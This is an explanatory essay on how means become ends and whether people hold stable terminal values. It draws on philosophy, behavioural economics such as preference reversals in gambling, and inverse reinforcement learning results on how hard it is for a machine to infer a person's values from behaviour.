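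In the doctoral dissertation *Means versus Ends*, Meng-Hua Hsieh (2013) notes that it isn't clear how robust the effect is. Hsieh asked 69 people to imagine buying a savings certificate at one of two bank branches. The nearer branch, five minutes away, gave a $100 reward at once, and the other, six minutes away, gave $150 after three years. Some participants saw the rewards as 100 or 150 points, which they could exchange for the same sums at the same times. Beforehand, everyone read an invented article arguing either that markets can change or that they stay the same. Among those who had read that markets can change, points raised the share choosing the later reward from 16 to 53 per cent. Among the others, the share fell from 50 to 42 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

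These figures are shaky because the groups averaged only about 17 people. Even without points, the two articles produced a gap of 34 percentage points, nearly as large as the effect of the points. It is also doubtful that the people who switched were making a mistake, since turning $100 into $150 in three years is a return of more than 14 per cent a year, which a financial adviser might well recommend. The ice cream experiment is better evidence of an error, because the points led students to do more work for a less popular flavour.

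### How money and virtue become ends

People who act from habit may not much want what they are doing, but Mill's account of money is about people who want it intensely. He writes that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of "glittering pebbles", because it is worth only what it will buy. Yet people often want to have money more than they want to spend it, and this wish can keep growing while their other desires fade. An old man who has few tastes left but is passionate about his bank balance cannot be thinking mainly of what he will buy.

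Mill explains how people come to want a means for its own sake by association. A person who keeps thinking of money together with the things it buys comes to want the money itself. Mill thinks the love of power and fame grows in the same way, though these also seem to give some immediate pleasure. Because money, power and fame help people get nearly everything else they want, the desire for them can become stronger than any of the desires they serve.

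He gives the same account of virtue. People at first want to be good only because it brings pleasure and, especially, protects them from pain. In time they may love virtue for itself, even when it does them no good.

Mill needed this account to argue that people desire nothing but happiness, by which he meant pleasure and the absence of pain. Someone who wants money for its own sake looks like a counterexample, so he replied that money had become *part* of that person's happiness. G. E. Moore, in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), called this an obvious contradiction. He asked whether Mill could really mean that the coins themselves were part of a pleasant feeling. If Mill answered that the thought of having the coins is what is pleasant, which is close to what he says about virtue, then the miser would want that thought for its own sake and the coins only as a means to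 it, so money would not have become an end.

Moore's objection is strong, but it doesn't refute Mill's psychological account. One can agree that association leads some people to want money for itself without agreeing that money is part of their happiness.

The American psychologist Gordon Allport left happiness out of his account. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (1937), he argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones but no longer depend on them. A man who went to sea to earn a living may later become a wealthy banker and still long for the sea. A good craftsman keeps up his standards even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on them. Allport was arguing against psychologists who traced adult interests back to a few basic drives, and he thought the origin of a motive did not explain its present strength.

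Some of Allport's evidence was weaker than these examples. He cited rats that kept scratching their ears after the irritation had healed. This shows that behaviour can outlast its cause, but the rats are more like the forgetful man with his tonic than the banker who longs for the sea. In *Pattern and Growth in Personality* (1961), Allport himself distinguished routines and addictions that persist from interests and values that people make part of themselves.

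Neither Mill nor Allport says much about why one means becomes an end while another remains only a means. Arie Kruglanski, Ayelet Fishbach and colleagues (2018) proposed some conditions in *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation*. They argue that people do something for its own sake to the extent that they see doing it and reaching its goal as the same thing. The researchers call this fusion, and expect it to be stronger when the activity and the goal have often gone together, when they resemble each other, when the activity serves only that goal, and when the goal follows quickly.

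Kaitlin Woolley and Fishbach (2018) tested the effect of reward timing in *It's About Time*. In one experiment, participants looked for differences between two pictures. Some expected a bonus as soon as they finished, and others expected the same bonus a month later. Once there was no bonus left to earn, people in the immediate group were more likely to continue. An immediate bonus also increased people's interest in the task compared with no bonus at all. In another study, an earlier reward made the activity itself more enjoyable but did not make its outcome seem more important.

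Playing a picture puzzle for a little longer is very different from a miser's love of gold, and the experiments did not follow anyone for years. The theory also fits poorly with Mill's main example, money. Money serves almost every goal a person has, which under the theory should weaken its fusion with any one of them, but Mill thought this was why the love of money is so strong. If Kruglanski and colleagues are right, a person should come to love gardening for its own sake more easily than money.

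### Taking an end for a means

People can also make the opposite error and think that something they want for itself is merely useful. A woman might say that she plays in a string quartet to keep her mind sharp. Her doctor tells her about exercises that would do this better in ten minutes a day, and she finds that she doesn't want to give up the quartet.

People can easily explain what an activity is useful for, and that often sounds more respectable than "I like it". Yudkowsky remarks in *Lost Purposes* that supposedly altruistic people sometimes give selfish arguments for altruism, and that others don't automatically notice. A volunteer who says the work will look good on her CV may be leaving out most of why she goes.

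Treating an end as a means may also change what a person wants. In *Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward*, Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) studied 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some agreed to draw for a certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the rest drew and got nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom, with no certificate on offer. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent about 9 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 18 per cent for those who had received it as a surprise and 17 per cent for those who had received nothing.

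The children who received a surprise certificate did not lose interest in drawing, so receiving a reward was not enough to cause the loss. Lepper and colleagues suggested that the children who had expected a certificate came to think they were drawing to get it. If so, they first mistook their reason for drawing and then came to want to draw less.

Later reviews disagreed about how common this is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce (1994) found little overall harm from rewards, while Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments and found that expected prizes and payments tended to reduce people's later interest in enjoyable tasks. That finding need not conflict with Woolley and Fishbach's result, because the children already loved drawing, whereas few people already have a strong interest in spotting differences between pictures.

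### Is the miser making a mistake?

Suppose a man of seventy has far more money than he will ever spend, yet he heats only one room in winter and enjoys nothing more than watching the total rise. Before calling this a mistake, we would have to check that money really is an end for him. He may be afraid of an expensive old age, in which case the money is still a means and he may have misjudged the risk. Or he may be saving only out of habit. Mill allows for another possibility when he says that such a person "is made, or thinks he would be made, happy" by having the money. If the man expects the next hundred thousand to make him happy and it won't, he has a false belief, like the man who thinks the tonic cures his colds.

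Suppose he knows that he can afford any care he might need, remembers what he was originally saving for, and accepts that a larger balance will not cheer him up, but still wants one.

One can argue that this is a mistake because money is worth only what it buys, and he is not going to buy anything. His love of it grew out of other wants that he has since lost or neglected. Yudkowsky writes that by the standards of decision theory it is not sane for instrumental value to become independent of terminal value. The man also goes cold to keep his money, which he once wanted partly in order to be warm. If he still minds the cold, a friend who persuaded him to heat a second room would be helping him get something he wants.

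The argument for calling it a new terminal value starts from virtue. Mill thought honesty could become an end by the same process as money, and nobody tries to talk an honest woman out of honesty by reminding her that she first told the truth to stay out of trouble. If every end acquired this way were a mistake, the banker would be wrong to love the sea, and adults would have little more than the wants they had as infants. Mill thought life would be "a poor thing" without acquired pleasures, because they last longer than the primitive ones and can fill more of a person's life. He even approved of loving money, as long as it didn't do more harm than good to the general happiness. He ranked virtue higher because of what it does for other people, which is a good reason to prefer honest people to misers but doesn't show that the miser is wrong about what he wants.

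Decision theory settles less than Yudkowsky's remark suggests. It rules out pursuing something *as a means* when it no longer leads to anything else the person wants, but it doesn't restrict what a person may want for its own sake, which could include a growing bank balance.

The case that money has become a terminal value for the man is stronger. He still wants it after every correction about its consequences, and having first wanted it as a means does not make it a means now. Korsgaard distinguishes valuing a thing from its being valuable, so whether money deserves his devotion is a separate question. He does suffer from the cold, but that may only show that he has two conflicting ends. He might give up the money if he were better informed about his whole life, but the honest woman might also give something up if she were better informed about hers.

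Real misers have rarely been through all these corrections, so a friend will usually have to guess. The friend could offer to pay for heating the second room. If the man accepts and sits there contentedly all winter, he still wanted to be warm. If he asks for the cash instead, that suggests he now wants money for its own sake.

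## Are there terminal values there to be known?

The friend who offers to heat the miser's second room assumes that the miser has a preference to reveal. Perhaps he does, and has never found out whether he wants warmth more than money. But his answer might depend on how the friend makes the offer. He might accept the heating as a gift but refuse to buy it at a tenth of the price, with no deeper preference behind either reply. Or he might have no answer until he decides what he wants to do with his remaining years.

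Each of these possibilities has defenders among people who study values, and each requires a value learner to do something different. A machine can search for a value that already exists, but searching will not help if the person forms the value only when asked or has yet to choose it.

### Learning to like ant larvae

People often talk as if they had been wrong about what they wanted. Someone thought she wanted to be a lawyer, for example, then tried it and found it dull. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, take such remarks literally. An animal can learn, in the sense of adapting its behaviour to its surroundings, without having beliefs about anything, but a person who says "I thought I wanted X" is reporting a belief about her own values. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that people have a rough idea of what they value and correct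 it as evidence comes in.

It is not obvious what could count as evidence of a person's values, because how the world ought to be doesn't seem to follow from facts about how it is. Wentworth and Lorell propose felt reward, meaning the brain's signals of enjoyment, disgust and the like. Unlike the rewards in a reward function, a felt reward is only evidence of what a person values, as a thermometer reading is evidence of the temperature.

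Their example is a diner who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish. She enjoys the taste, so she concludes that escamoles are good. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae. She pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how good they are. Someone else says they are very healthy. This gives her no particular pleasure, but she already values health, so she raises her estimate to the extent that she trusts the speaker. Finally, she reflects that she recoils from any insect near her mouth and would probably have felt disgusted whatever her values were. She therefore treats the disgust as weak evidence and reverses part of the reduction she made because of it.

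Statisticians call this last step "explaining away". If the pavement is wet, either rain or a lawn sprinkler could be responsible, and learning that the sprinkler was on makes rain less likely. Suppose the diner at first thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that eating escamoles goes against her values, and an even chance that she has an automatic aversion to insects. Either would disgust her. The chance of her feeling disgust is then 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6, and once she feels it, the chance that escamoles go against her values rises to 0.2 / 0.6, or 33 per cent. If she then remembers gagging at a cricket and becomes certain of the aversion, she would have felt disgust anyway, so the chance drops back to 20 per cent. If the aversion disgusts her only four times in five, the chance drops to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8), or about 24 per cent, which is the partial correction in the example.

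The diner has learned about a dish, but it isn't clear that she has learned about a terminal value. The news about health makes escamoles look better as a means. Even the taste gives her a reason to want the flavour, and she would presumably be as happy with another food that had it. Her estimate of the dish's value mixes terminal and interim value. To learn what she ultimately wants, she would have to ask why she values health, which she already counts as valuable without having recorded why.

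### Did she always like them?

Some readers of the post objected that the diner had not discovered a value. One argued that a person who tries something and finds it disappointing has learned about the thing, not about her values, and that there is no sensible answer to whether she liked escamoles before she had eaten any. On this view, a teenager who grows out of a philosophy of life has changed, as wine changes in a barrel, rather than discovered values that were there all along.

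Wentworth and Lorell answer this in a sequel, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object that exists nowhere else. Viewers can still learn about the object, such as by noticing a scratch they had missed, because the best way to summarize and predict the pictures is to treat them as views of one object. They argue that values are real in the same sense if a person's felt rewards are easiest to summarize as coming from one consistent set of values.

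This gives them a way to tell discovery from change. If the object on the screen looks different from before, the object has changed, but if the scratch was visible in the earlier pictures too, only the viewer's beliefs have changed. A man may think he would do almost anything for power, then find that he is squeamish about trampling on people to get it. If he realizes that he would have been squeamish at any earlier time, he was wrong about his values. But pregnancy and ageing can alter the rewards themselves, so Wentworth and Lorell count their effects as changes in values. The diner "always liked" escamoles only in the sense that she would have enjoyed the taste last year too.

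Wentworth and Lorell accept that a person's rewards might not fit any consistent set of values, in which case the sceptic would be right. Their claim is therefore empirical, but they offer no measurements to support it.

A harder question is which rewards to count. Wentworth and Lorell compare a drug rush to a fault in the television, so someone who feels the rush should attribute it to the drug, not to a change in her values. Another reader replied that because there is no real object behind the screen, nothing determines whether a strange picture is a fault. Suppose a woman who loves singing finds it meaningless while she is ill. Either the illness is distorting her rewards or she values singing only when she is well, and everything she will ever feel is consistent with both explanations.

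One author accepted that the evidence can leave such questions open, and compared values to the temperature of a gas. In a standard statistical model, even someone who knew the speed of every particle would be slightly unsure of the temperature, yet temperature is still a useful idea. The comparison works where the remaining doubt is small. But the doubt isn't small when two people with the same feelings disagree about whether a pleasant illusion would be as good as the real thing, because they could end up wanting very different lives.

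### Michelle and the tree

Some learning also does not require the value to have been there beforehand. Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, describes Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after office plants. One tree had lost nearly all its leaves, and she decided to save it because a replacement would be expensive. She pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. She found this thrilling. She came to want to care for trees, then more generally to bring living things back to health, and she planned her next job around that.

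Michelle began with an interim value, saving her employer money, and ended with a terminal one. Mill described means turning into ends by association, but Millgram thinks Michelle's pleasure was a *reason* for her new end. He compares pleasure to seeing milk in a refrigerator. Someone who sees the milk is convinced it is there without inferring it from other beliefs. In the same way, Millgram argues, to take pleasure in something is to judge, while experiencing it, that it is desirable. Both kinds of judgment can be wrong, as when a conjuror tricks someone's eyes or an addict takes pleasure in a drug.

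The obvious objection is that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and discovered a new source of it. Millgram replies that this is like thinking people investigate things in order to feel convinced. They usually end up with more convictions, but they want the truth, and they would not seek out smooth salesmen just to be persuaded of something. Likewise, Michelle wanted to tend trees, and she learned from her pleasure that tending them was worthwhile. Millgram adds that if she had cared only about the pleasure, she would not really have cared about the trees.

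This gives another reading of Hume's chain of questions, which stops when the man says he hates pain. Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that "it's pleasant" is a natural last answer when someone keeps asking "what do you want that for?" Millgram agrees, but thinks the answer means roughly "when I do it, I find it desirable" and does not name a further goal. It ends the questions as "I can see it" ends an argument about the milk.

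Millgram considers the objection that people who look into the same refrigerator agree about what is in it, whereas they take pleasure in different things. He replies that different things really are desirable for different people, so tending trees may suit Michelle and not someone else. That is reasonable, but it makes her judgment harder to check than the belief that there is milk in the refrigerator, which anyone can test by pouring some. If Michelle were bored with trees after a year, she might have misjudged them, or she might have had enough of them. Millgram's view allows for the second explanation, since he says that the twentieth cup of milk really is less desirable than the first.

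If Wentworth and Lorell are right, there are values for a value learner to find. They say that a person's values differ from what she says she wants, what she chooses and what she enjoys at the moment, though all three can be useful evidence. With enough evidence, a machine could in principle know her values better than she does. On Millgram's account, that knowledge would be less useful than it sounds. A machine that understood Michelle perfectly on the morning she came across the tree would have recorded that she wanted to avoid buying a new one. It would have been right about her ends that day, but that would not have helped her much in choosing her next job.

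### The bet they chose and the bet they priced higher

Psychologists found some of the best evidence against stored preferences by asking people about gambles. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) reported in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, one bet offered a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The other offered a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. On average they pay almost exactly the same:

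- Safe bet: (0.99 × $4) − (0.01 × $1) = $3.95
- Long shot: (0.33 × $16) − (0.67 × $2) = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 male students chose one bet from each of several such pairs. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one if they owned it. Someone who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. Yet 127 students put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

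Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment with buying prices instead of selling prices, and again with 14 students who played the bets for real money. These students made each decision three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the third. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), they moved the game to a casino in Las Vegas, where 44 people, including a sheep rancher, a mathematician and seven casino dealers, played with their own money.

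| Experiment | Chose the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| 173 students, imaginary selling prices | 83% of safe choices | 6% of long-shot choices |
| 66 students, imaginary buying prices | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, selling prices, real money | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, selling prices, favourable bets | 81% | 10% |

Carelessness would produce reversals in both directions, but far more went one way. The students were not indifferent either. In the first experiment they rated the strength of each preference on a four-point scale, and those who chose the safe bet gave an average rating of 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they did not.

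Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people think differently when they price a bet than when they choose between two. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually not by enough, so a bet that could win $16 gets a higher price than one that could win $4. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the chance of winning counts for more. The casino players also faced bets that lost money on average. For these, the explanation predicts that players would start from the possible loss and pay too much to escape the long shot. They did so in 76 per cent of the pairs where they had chosen the long shot. This makes it hard to argue that people set high prices just because they would rather gamble than sell.

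A person with reversed preferences can lose money by acting on them. Suppose a student pays $7 for the long shot, swaps it for the safe bet, which he prefers, and sells the safe bet for $3.90. He has lost $3.10 and has neither bet. Real buyers usually offer less than they would ask as sellers, so the loss would be smaller. He ought to change something, but he can't tell from the loss whether his choice or his prices were wrong.

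Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990) compared three views of people's values to three baseball umpires. The first calls balls and strikes as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. In 1972, Lichtenstein and Slovic sounded like the first umpire when they wrote that people's shortcuts may "do an injustice" to an underlying system of values. By 1995, in *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic was closer to the third, arguing that people often build their preferences as they answer.

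Gambles alone do not show that people construct their *terminal* values. A bet is a means to money, and money is usually a means to something else. The students wanted more money throughout, but were inconsistent about how good each bet was as a way of getting it. The more troubling cases are those where a person has to weigh several things they care about for their own sake against each other.

### The rational agent inside

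Economists have often responded to such findings by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention and information, perfect reasoning and complete self-control, and treat that as the person's real preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that economists who do this reason as if each human being were a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, without literally believing in such an agent.

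It is hard to know what the agent would say. Infante and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who had been given a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who were choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Valuing a mug so differently because of how it was offered seems irrational, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. In another experiment, office workers chose a snack for the following week. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, even for the same delivery time. The time of day at which they chose is not a good reason to want either a healthy or an unhealthy snack a week later.

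Psychologists can explain these results by what people were paying attention to. Infante and colleagues argue that calling one pattern of attention correct and the rest errors adds nothing. They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying one energy supplier more than another charges for exactly the same product. In that case, anyone can tell which choice is better by comparing prices, without consulting the customer's inner self.

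Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questioned these criticisms. As Infante and colleagues report his argument, his example is Joe, who buys cake in a cafeteria when it is prominently displayed, but cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his sugar binges. Hausman thought this showed that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and that one could say so without imagining a rational agent inside him.

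In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues reply by telling more of the story. Joe cares about his health and his looks, but he also thinks small pleasures matter and that a person can stick too rigidly to his resolutions. In the cafeteria, feeling hungry, he weighs all this up and chooses the cake. Later he sees his waistline in the mirror, weighs up the same things and regrets his choice. But if he had not had enough money for the cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. Asking Joe which of these moments shows his true self does not help, because his answer may depend on whether he is asked by the mirror or by the cakes.

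This is the best case for saying that people construct their values, but it also shows the claim's limits. Joe cares about health, appearance and pleasure in both places, but how much of one he would give up for another changes. In Yudkowsky's model of a decision-maker, the things that add to an outcome's score may be stable while their weights are not. The brother with the penicillin would presumably want his sister alive however anyone framed the question, but he might not have a settled view of how much of his savings he would give for an extra one per cent chance of saving her.

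The missing numbers matter even though the ends are still there. People don't need help to see that health and cake are both good, but most difficult decisions are about the numbers.

Economists may still be able to defend the idea of a true preference. *The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that rationality can mean consistency among a person's attitudes rather than an inner process of correct reasoning, so no inner agent would be needed. This makes the idea less mysterious, but consistency alone doesn't determine what Joe truly prefers, because he could become consistent either by eating more fruit or by worrying less about his waistline.

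Constructed preferences pose a different problem for a value learner than noisy ones. If people held a fixed preference and reported it carelessly, their errors would tend to cancel out over many answers. But a machine that learned only from the students' choices would favour the safe bet in many pairs where one that learned only from their prices favoured the long shot, and more data would make each machine more confident. Each would have learned how people answer one kind of question. The designer would still have to decide which kind to use, and could not settle that from the answers.

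### Deliberating about ends

People also think about what to aim for and make up their minds. The examples so far have shown the person as rather passive, since the diner discovers her values and Joe's depend on where he is standing.

Aristotle seems to deny that we can reason about our ends. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he says that we deliberate about what contributes to ends and not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for example, does not deliberate about whether to heal. If he is right, reasoning starts only once the ends are in place. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962). He argued that people deliberate largely because they have several ends that conflict, so choosing a means also involves deciding how much each end matters.

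In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), David Wiggins thought Aristotle's remark was less restrictive than it looked. The Greek phrase that translators used to render as "means" can also cover what an end consists in. The doctor takes for granted that he should heal, but he may have to think hard about what health would amount to for a patient of eighty with a bad hip who still wants to dance. A person who wants an entertaining evening mostly needs to work out what would count as one. A taxi to dinner with two old friends is a means to that evening, but the dinner, if it goes well, is the entertaining evening itself.

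Henry Richardson developed this idea in *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994). To specify an end is to replace it with a narrower one that still counts as a way of achieving it, for example by saying where, when, how or with whom. A retired man who wants "to be useful" might narrow this to teaching adults to read, near home, two days a week. Richardson held that people can judge a specification by how well it fits with their other ends. Teaching on Saturdays would fit badly if the man also wants to see more of his grandchildren, and he may then revise either aim until he can endorse both.

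Someone who thinks all reasoning is about means can object that a hidden end must be guiding the process. Millgram imagines a man who sets out wanting a blender and decides that he wants a food processor instead. The objector says his real end must have been a glamorous kitchen gadget. But then the man thinks further and buys expensive spices, so the objector has to say that his end was excitement in the kitchen. Each change of mind makes the supposed end vaguer, until it becomes happiness, which Millgram calls a "dummy goal". Everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can look for means to happiness before deciding what it would consist of.

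That reply is convincing about happiness, but less so when a person rejects a specification because it feels wrong. If the retired man finds after a month that he dislikes teaching but loves repairing the classroom furniture, he could say that he has narrowed down a vague end, or that he has discovered what he wanted from the start. There may be no fact about which description is correct. Either way, a machine that asked him on his last day at work could have learned only that he wanted to be useful.

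### Taking up an end in order to have one

Choosing a terminal value for a reason sounds paradoxical. If a man takes up gardening to give his life purpose, gardening looks like a means to having a purpose, and so like an interim value.

In *Choosing Ends* (1994), David Schmidtz resolves the paradox by describing "maieutic" ends (from the Greek word for midwifery), which a person achieves by acquiring other ends. For example, a student who wants to settle on a career does so by coming to want the things that a particular career involves, such as treating patients well. Once she has those wants, she has achieved her earlier end. She acquired them in order to settle on a career, but she does not sit up late with a patient for that reason.

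The usual test for an interim value is whether the person would drop it once it stopped being useful, and this test supports Schmidtz. A couple may decide to have a child partly because they want someone to live for. If the mother later finds another purpose, such as politics, she still wants her daughter to do well. She can love her daughter for her own sake even though she wanted a child for a purpose.

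Harry Frankfurt goes further in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). He argues that people need final ends because they need something worthwhile to do. Without any, they would have no reason to do one thing rather than another, and would sink into a boredom that Frankfurt regards as a threat to the self. A final end is useful because it gives a point to the activity that serves it. Frankfurt concludes that people choosing an end should consider the life they would lead pursuing it as well as the end's own value. A modest end that calls for years of varied and absorbing work might be a better choice than a grand one that leaves a person with little to do.

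Hume thought that means get all their appeal from the end, but for Frankfurt, part of an end's appeal can come from the means. People who have taken up an end usually can't exchange it freely for another, even one that would have suited them as well at the start. The gardener might have been just as happy if he had taken up woodwork instead, but after ten years he would not let his roses die to switch to it. This is a reply to the objection that if any absorbing end will do, a person could swap one for another whenever it became inconvenient, and it would hardly be an end at all.

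### When neither option is better

Some decisions remain hard even after careful reasoning, and Ruth Chang argues that more information would not always help. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she describes someone who thinks neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of jasmine tea tastes better to him than the other. The two may still not be equally good. If they were, a slightly more fragrant cup of the tea, which is better than the original tea, would also have to be better than the coffee, and he may not think it is.

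Suppose the coffee and the tea each score 5 in Yudkowsky's model. Improving the tea a little raises it to 5.1, so he should now prefer it. If he reasonably doesn't, no pair of numbers fits his judgments. Chang explains this by saying that the two drinks are "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not exactly equal.

An objection is that either one drink is better or the two are equally good, and the man can't tell which. That is often plausible for a choice between careers, since nobody knows how either would turn out. Chang picked an example about taste because it seems to leave little room for ignorance. The man has tried both drinks, and the question is only how they taste to him. Anyone persuaded by Schwitzgebel's doubts about introspection will find the example less decisive.

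In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang argues that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one of them and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Suppose a woman has spent months deciding between a post as a village doctor and a research job. By committing to the village, she makes the good of its people count for more in her life. She has not discovered that she preferred it all along, though she may later describe it that way.

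A value learner that studied her the week before could correctly learn that she would refuse a third job that paid more and helped no one, and that she cares about both medicine and discovery. It might also correctly predict that she would choose the village. But it would be wrong to tell her that this is what she really wants, because it isn't yet, and if she believed it she might stop deliberating.

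## Can behaviour reveal a person's terminal values?

People often can't say what they ultimately want, and their answers can depend on how someone asks. An obvious alternative is to watch what they do instead.

Economists have long inferred people's preferences from their choices, using the theory of revealed preference that Paul Samuelson developed in the 1930s and 1940s. If a shopper buys apples when she could have had pears for the same money, her purchase reveals that she prefers apples. If she buys pears the next day at the same prices, her choices are inconsistent, which the theory does not allow. As long as her purchases obey rules of this kind, an economist can construct a ranking that accounts for all of them without asking her anything.

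The ranking covers what she buys but not why. She may love apples, or she may be buying them for her horse. The method also assumes that she buys what is best for her. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) calls this approximation often acceptable, but points out that someone who misses a goal he could have reached did not necessarily want to miss it.

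### One run, several reward functions

Much of what people do is a step towards something later. Ng and Russell (2000) dealt with this kind of behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Their method assumes that the person acts optimally, but even then many reward functions usually fit the person's behaviour, a problem they called "degeneracy".

Hume's man and his morning run show how this happens. As before, running raises his chance of good health from 0.2 to 0.8. An observer who knows the odds but not the rewards sees only that he runs. Every row of this table would account for it:

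| The man | Reward for running | Reward for bed | Reward for good health | Value of running | Value of bed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs for his health | −1 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Cares even more about health | −1 | 1 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Likes running for itself | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the person gets nothing from any option, so running is as good as anything else. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that this explanation is always available, because any behaviour is optimal for such a person.

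The first and third rows disagree about whether running is a means or an end, yet they give both options exactly the same values. Even if the man sometimes slipped up and stayed in bed, he would slip up equally often in either case. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes to a reward function leave such behaviour the same. One of them, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ to every situation and changes the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′ as follows, where γ is the rate at which the person discounts the future:

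new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is 5 for good health and 0 for everything else, and ignore discounting. The man now gets nothing for being healthy, but 5 extra points for any step that makes him healthy. A run that makes him healthy earns −1 + 5 = 4 and a run that fails earns −1, which averages (0.8 × 4) + (0.2 × −1) = 3. Skalse and colleagues show that behaviour also stays the same if that average replaces the separate rewards for the two outcomes, which gives the third row. They do not discuss ends and means, but their result implies that no amount of watching this man on ordinary mornings would show whether running is an end or a means for him.

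Ng and Russell suggested ways to choose among the candidates. As The Gradient explains, they preferred rewards that put the observed behaviour well ahead of the alternatives, and rewards that were small and mostly zero. These preferences rule out the explanation that the man wants nothing, but in this example they favour the means over the end. A point of reward for running increases the run's lead over the alternatives by a whole point, whereas a point for good health increases it by only 0.6, so a liking for running explains the run with the least reward.

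A change in circumstances is more informative. If running stopped affecting his health, the man in the first row would stay in bed and the man in the third would still run. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed that, for people who choose well apart from random noise, observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can resolve this ambiguity. Such observations apply the usual test for an interim value to what people do instead of what they imagine doing.

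For many purposes, nobody needs to resolve the ambiguity about which values are terminal. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps used 110 million trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved its measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. This did not require knowing why anyone was travelling. Skalse and colleagues find that most of the ambiguity is harmless if a machine only has to choose well in the environment where it learned. It becomes dangerous when the machine applies what it learned in a different environment, where the things people pursued as means may no longer lead to what they ultimately want.

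The test of changed circumstances also assumes that the man knows running has stopped helping and acts sensibly on that knowledge.

### Cake for breakfast

Armstrong and Mindermann asked what an observer could learn without assuming that people choose sensibly. They imagined an observer who knows a person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. A planner and a reward function together produce this policy, and the observer has to work out both. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and trying to identify the first.

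Any reward function provably fits any policy if the planner is free to vary. The proof takes one line, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed behaviour.

Suppose Nora eats a slice of cake every morning when she could have porridge. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three very simple combinations that fit any policy, and these are what they say about Nora:

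| Nora | Her planner | Reward for cake | Reward for porridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is rational and loves cake | Picks whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 |
| Is indifferent and eats it by rote | Eats cake whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |
| Is perfectly irrational and hates cake | Picks whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 |

A helpful machine would bring the first Nora more cake and take it away from the third, and its actions would make no difference to the second.

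Watching her for longer does not help, because each account fits everything she would ever do. If her doctor's warning would make her switch to porridge, then on the first account she loves porridge after a warning, on the second she switches by rote, and on the third she has come to hate porridge. If she says "I love cake", then on the third account she says it because she hates saying it. A change of circumstances could distinguish the man who runs for his health from the man who likes running, but only because both men choose sensibly.

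The first account leaves Nora with no interim values, although it looks the most reasonable of the three. Its planner considers only immediate reward, so every step she takes, even walking to the bakery in the rain, has to be rewarding in itself.

### How wrong a helper could be

Armstrong and Mindermann measure how bad a wrong guess is by *regret*, the difference between the best score a machine could have achieved for the person and the score it achieves. They use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017), who showed that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret across all policies and reward functions.

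For example, suppose a machine serves Nora either cake or porridge for breakfast on ten mornings. She loves one and hates the other, but the machine has no evidence of which. Each breakfast she loves scores 1 and each one she hates scores −1. The right choice every day scores 10 and the wrong one scores −10, so the largest possible regret is 20. If the machine alternates, it scores 0 and has a regret of 10 whichever food she loves. Serving either food more often would reduce its regret if she loves that food but increase it if she hates it, so no plan can guarantee a regret below 10.

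In general, a policy that scores *x* under one reward function scores −*x* under the opposite one. Its regrets under the two therefore add up to the difference between the best and worst possible scores, so at least one must be half that difference or more.

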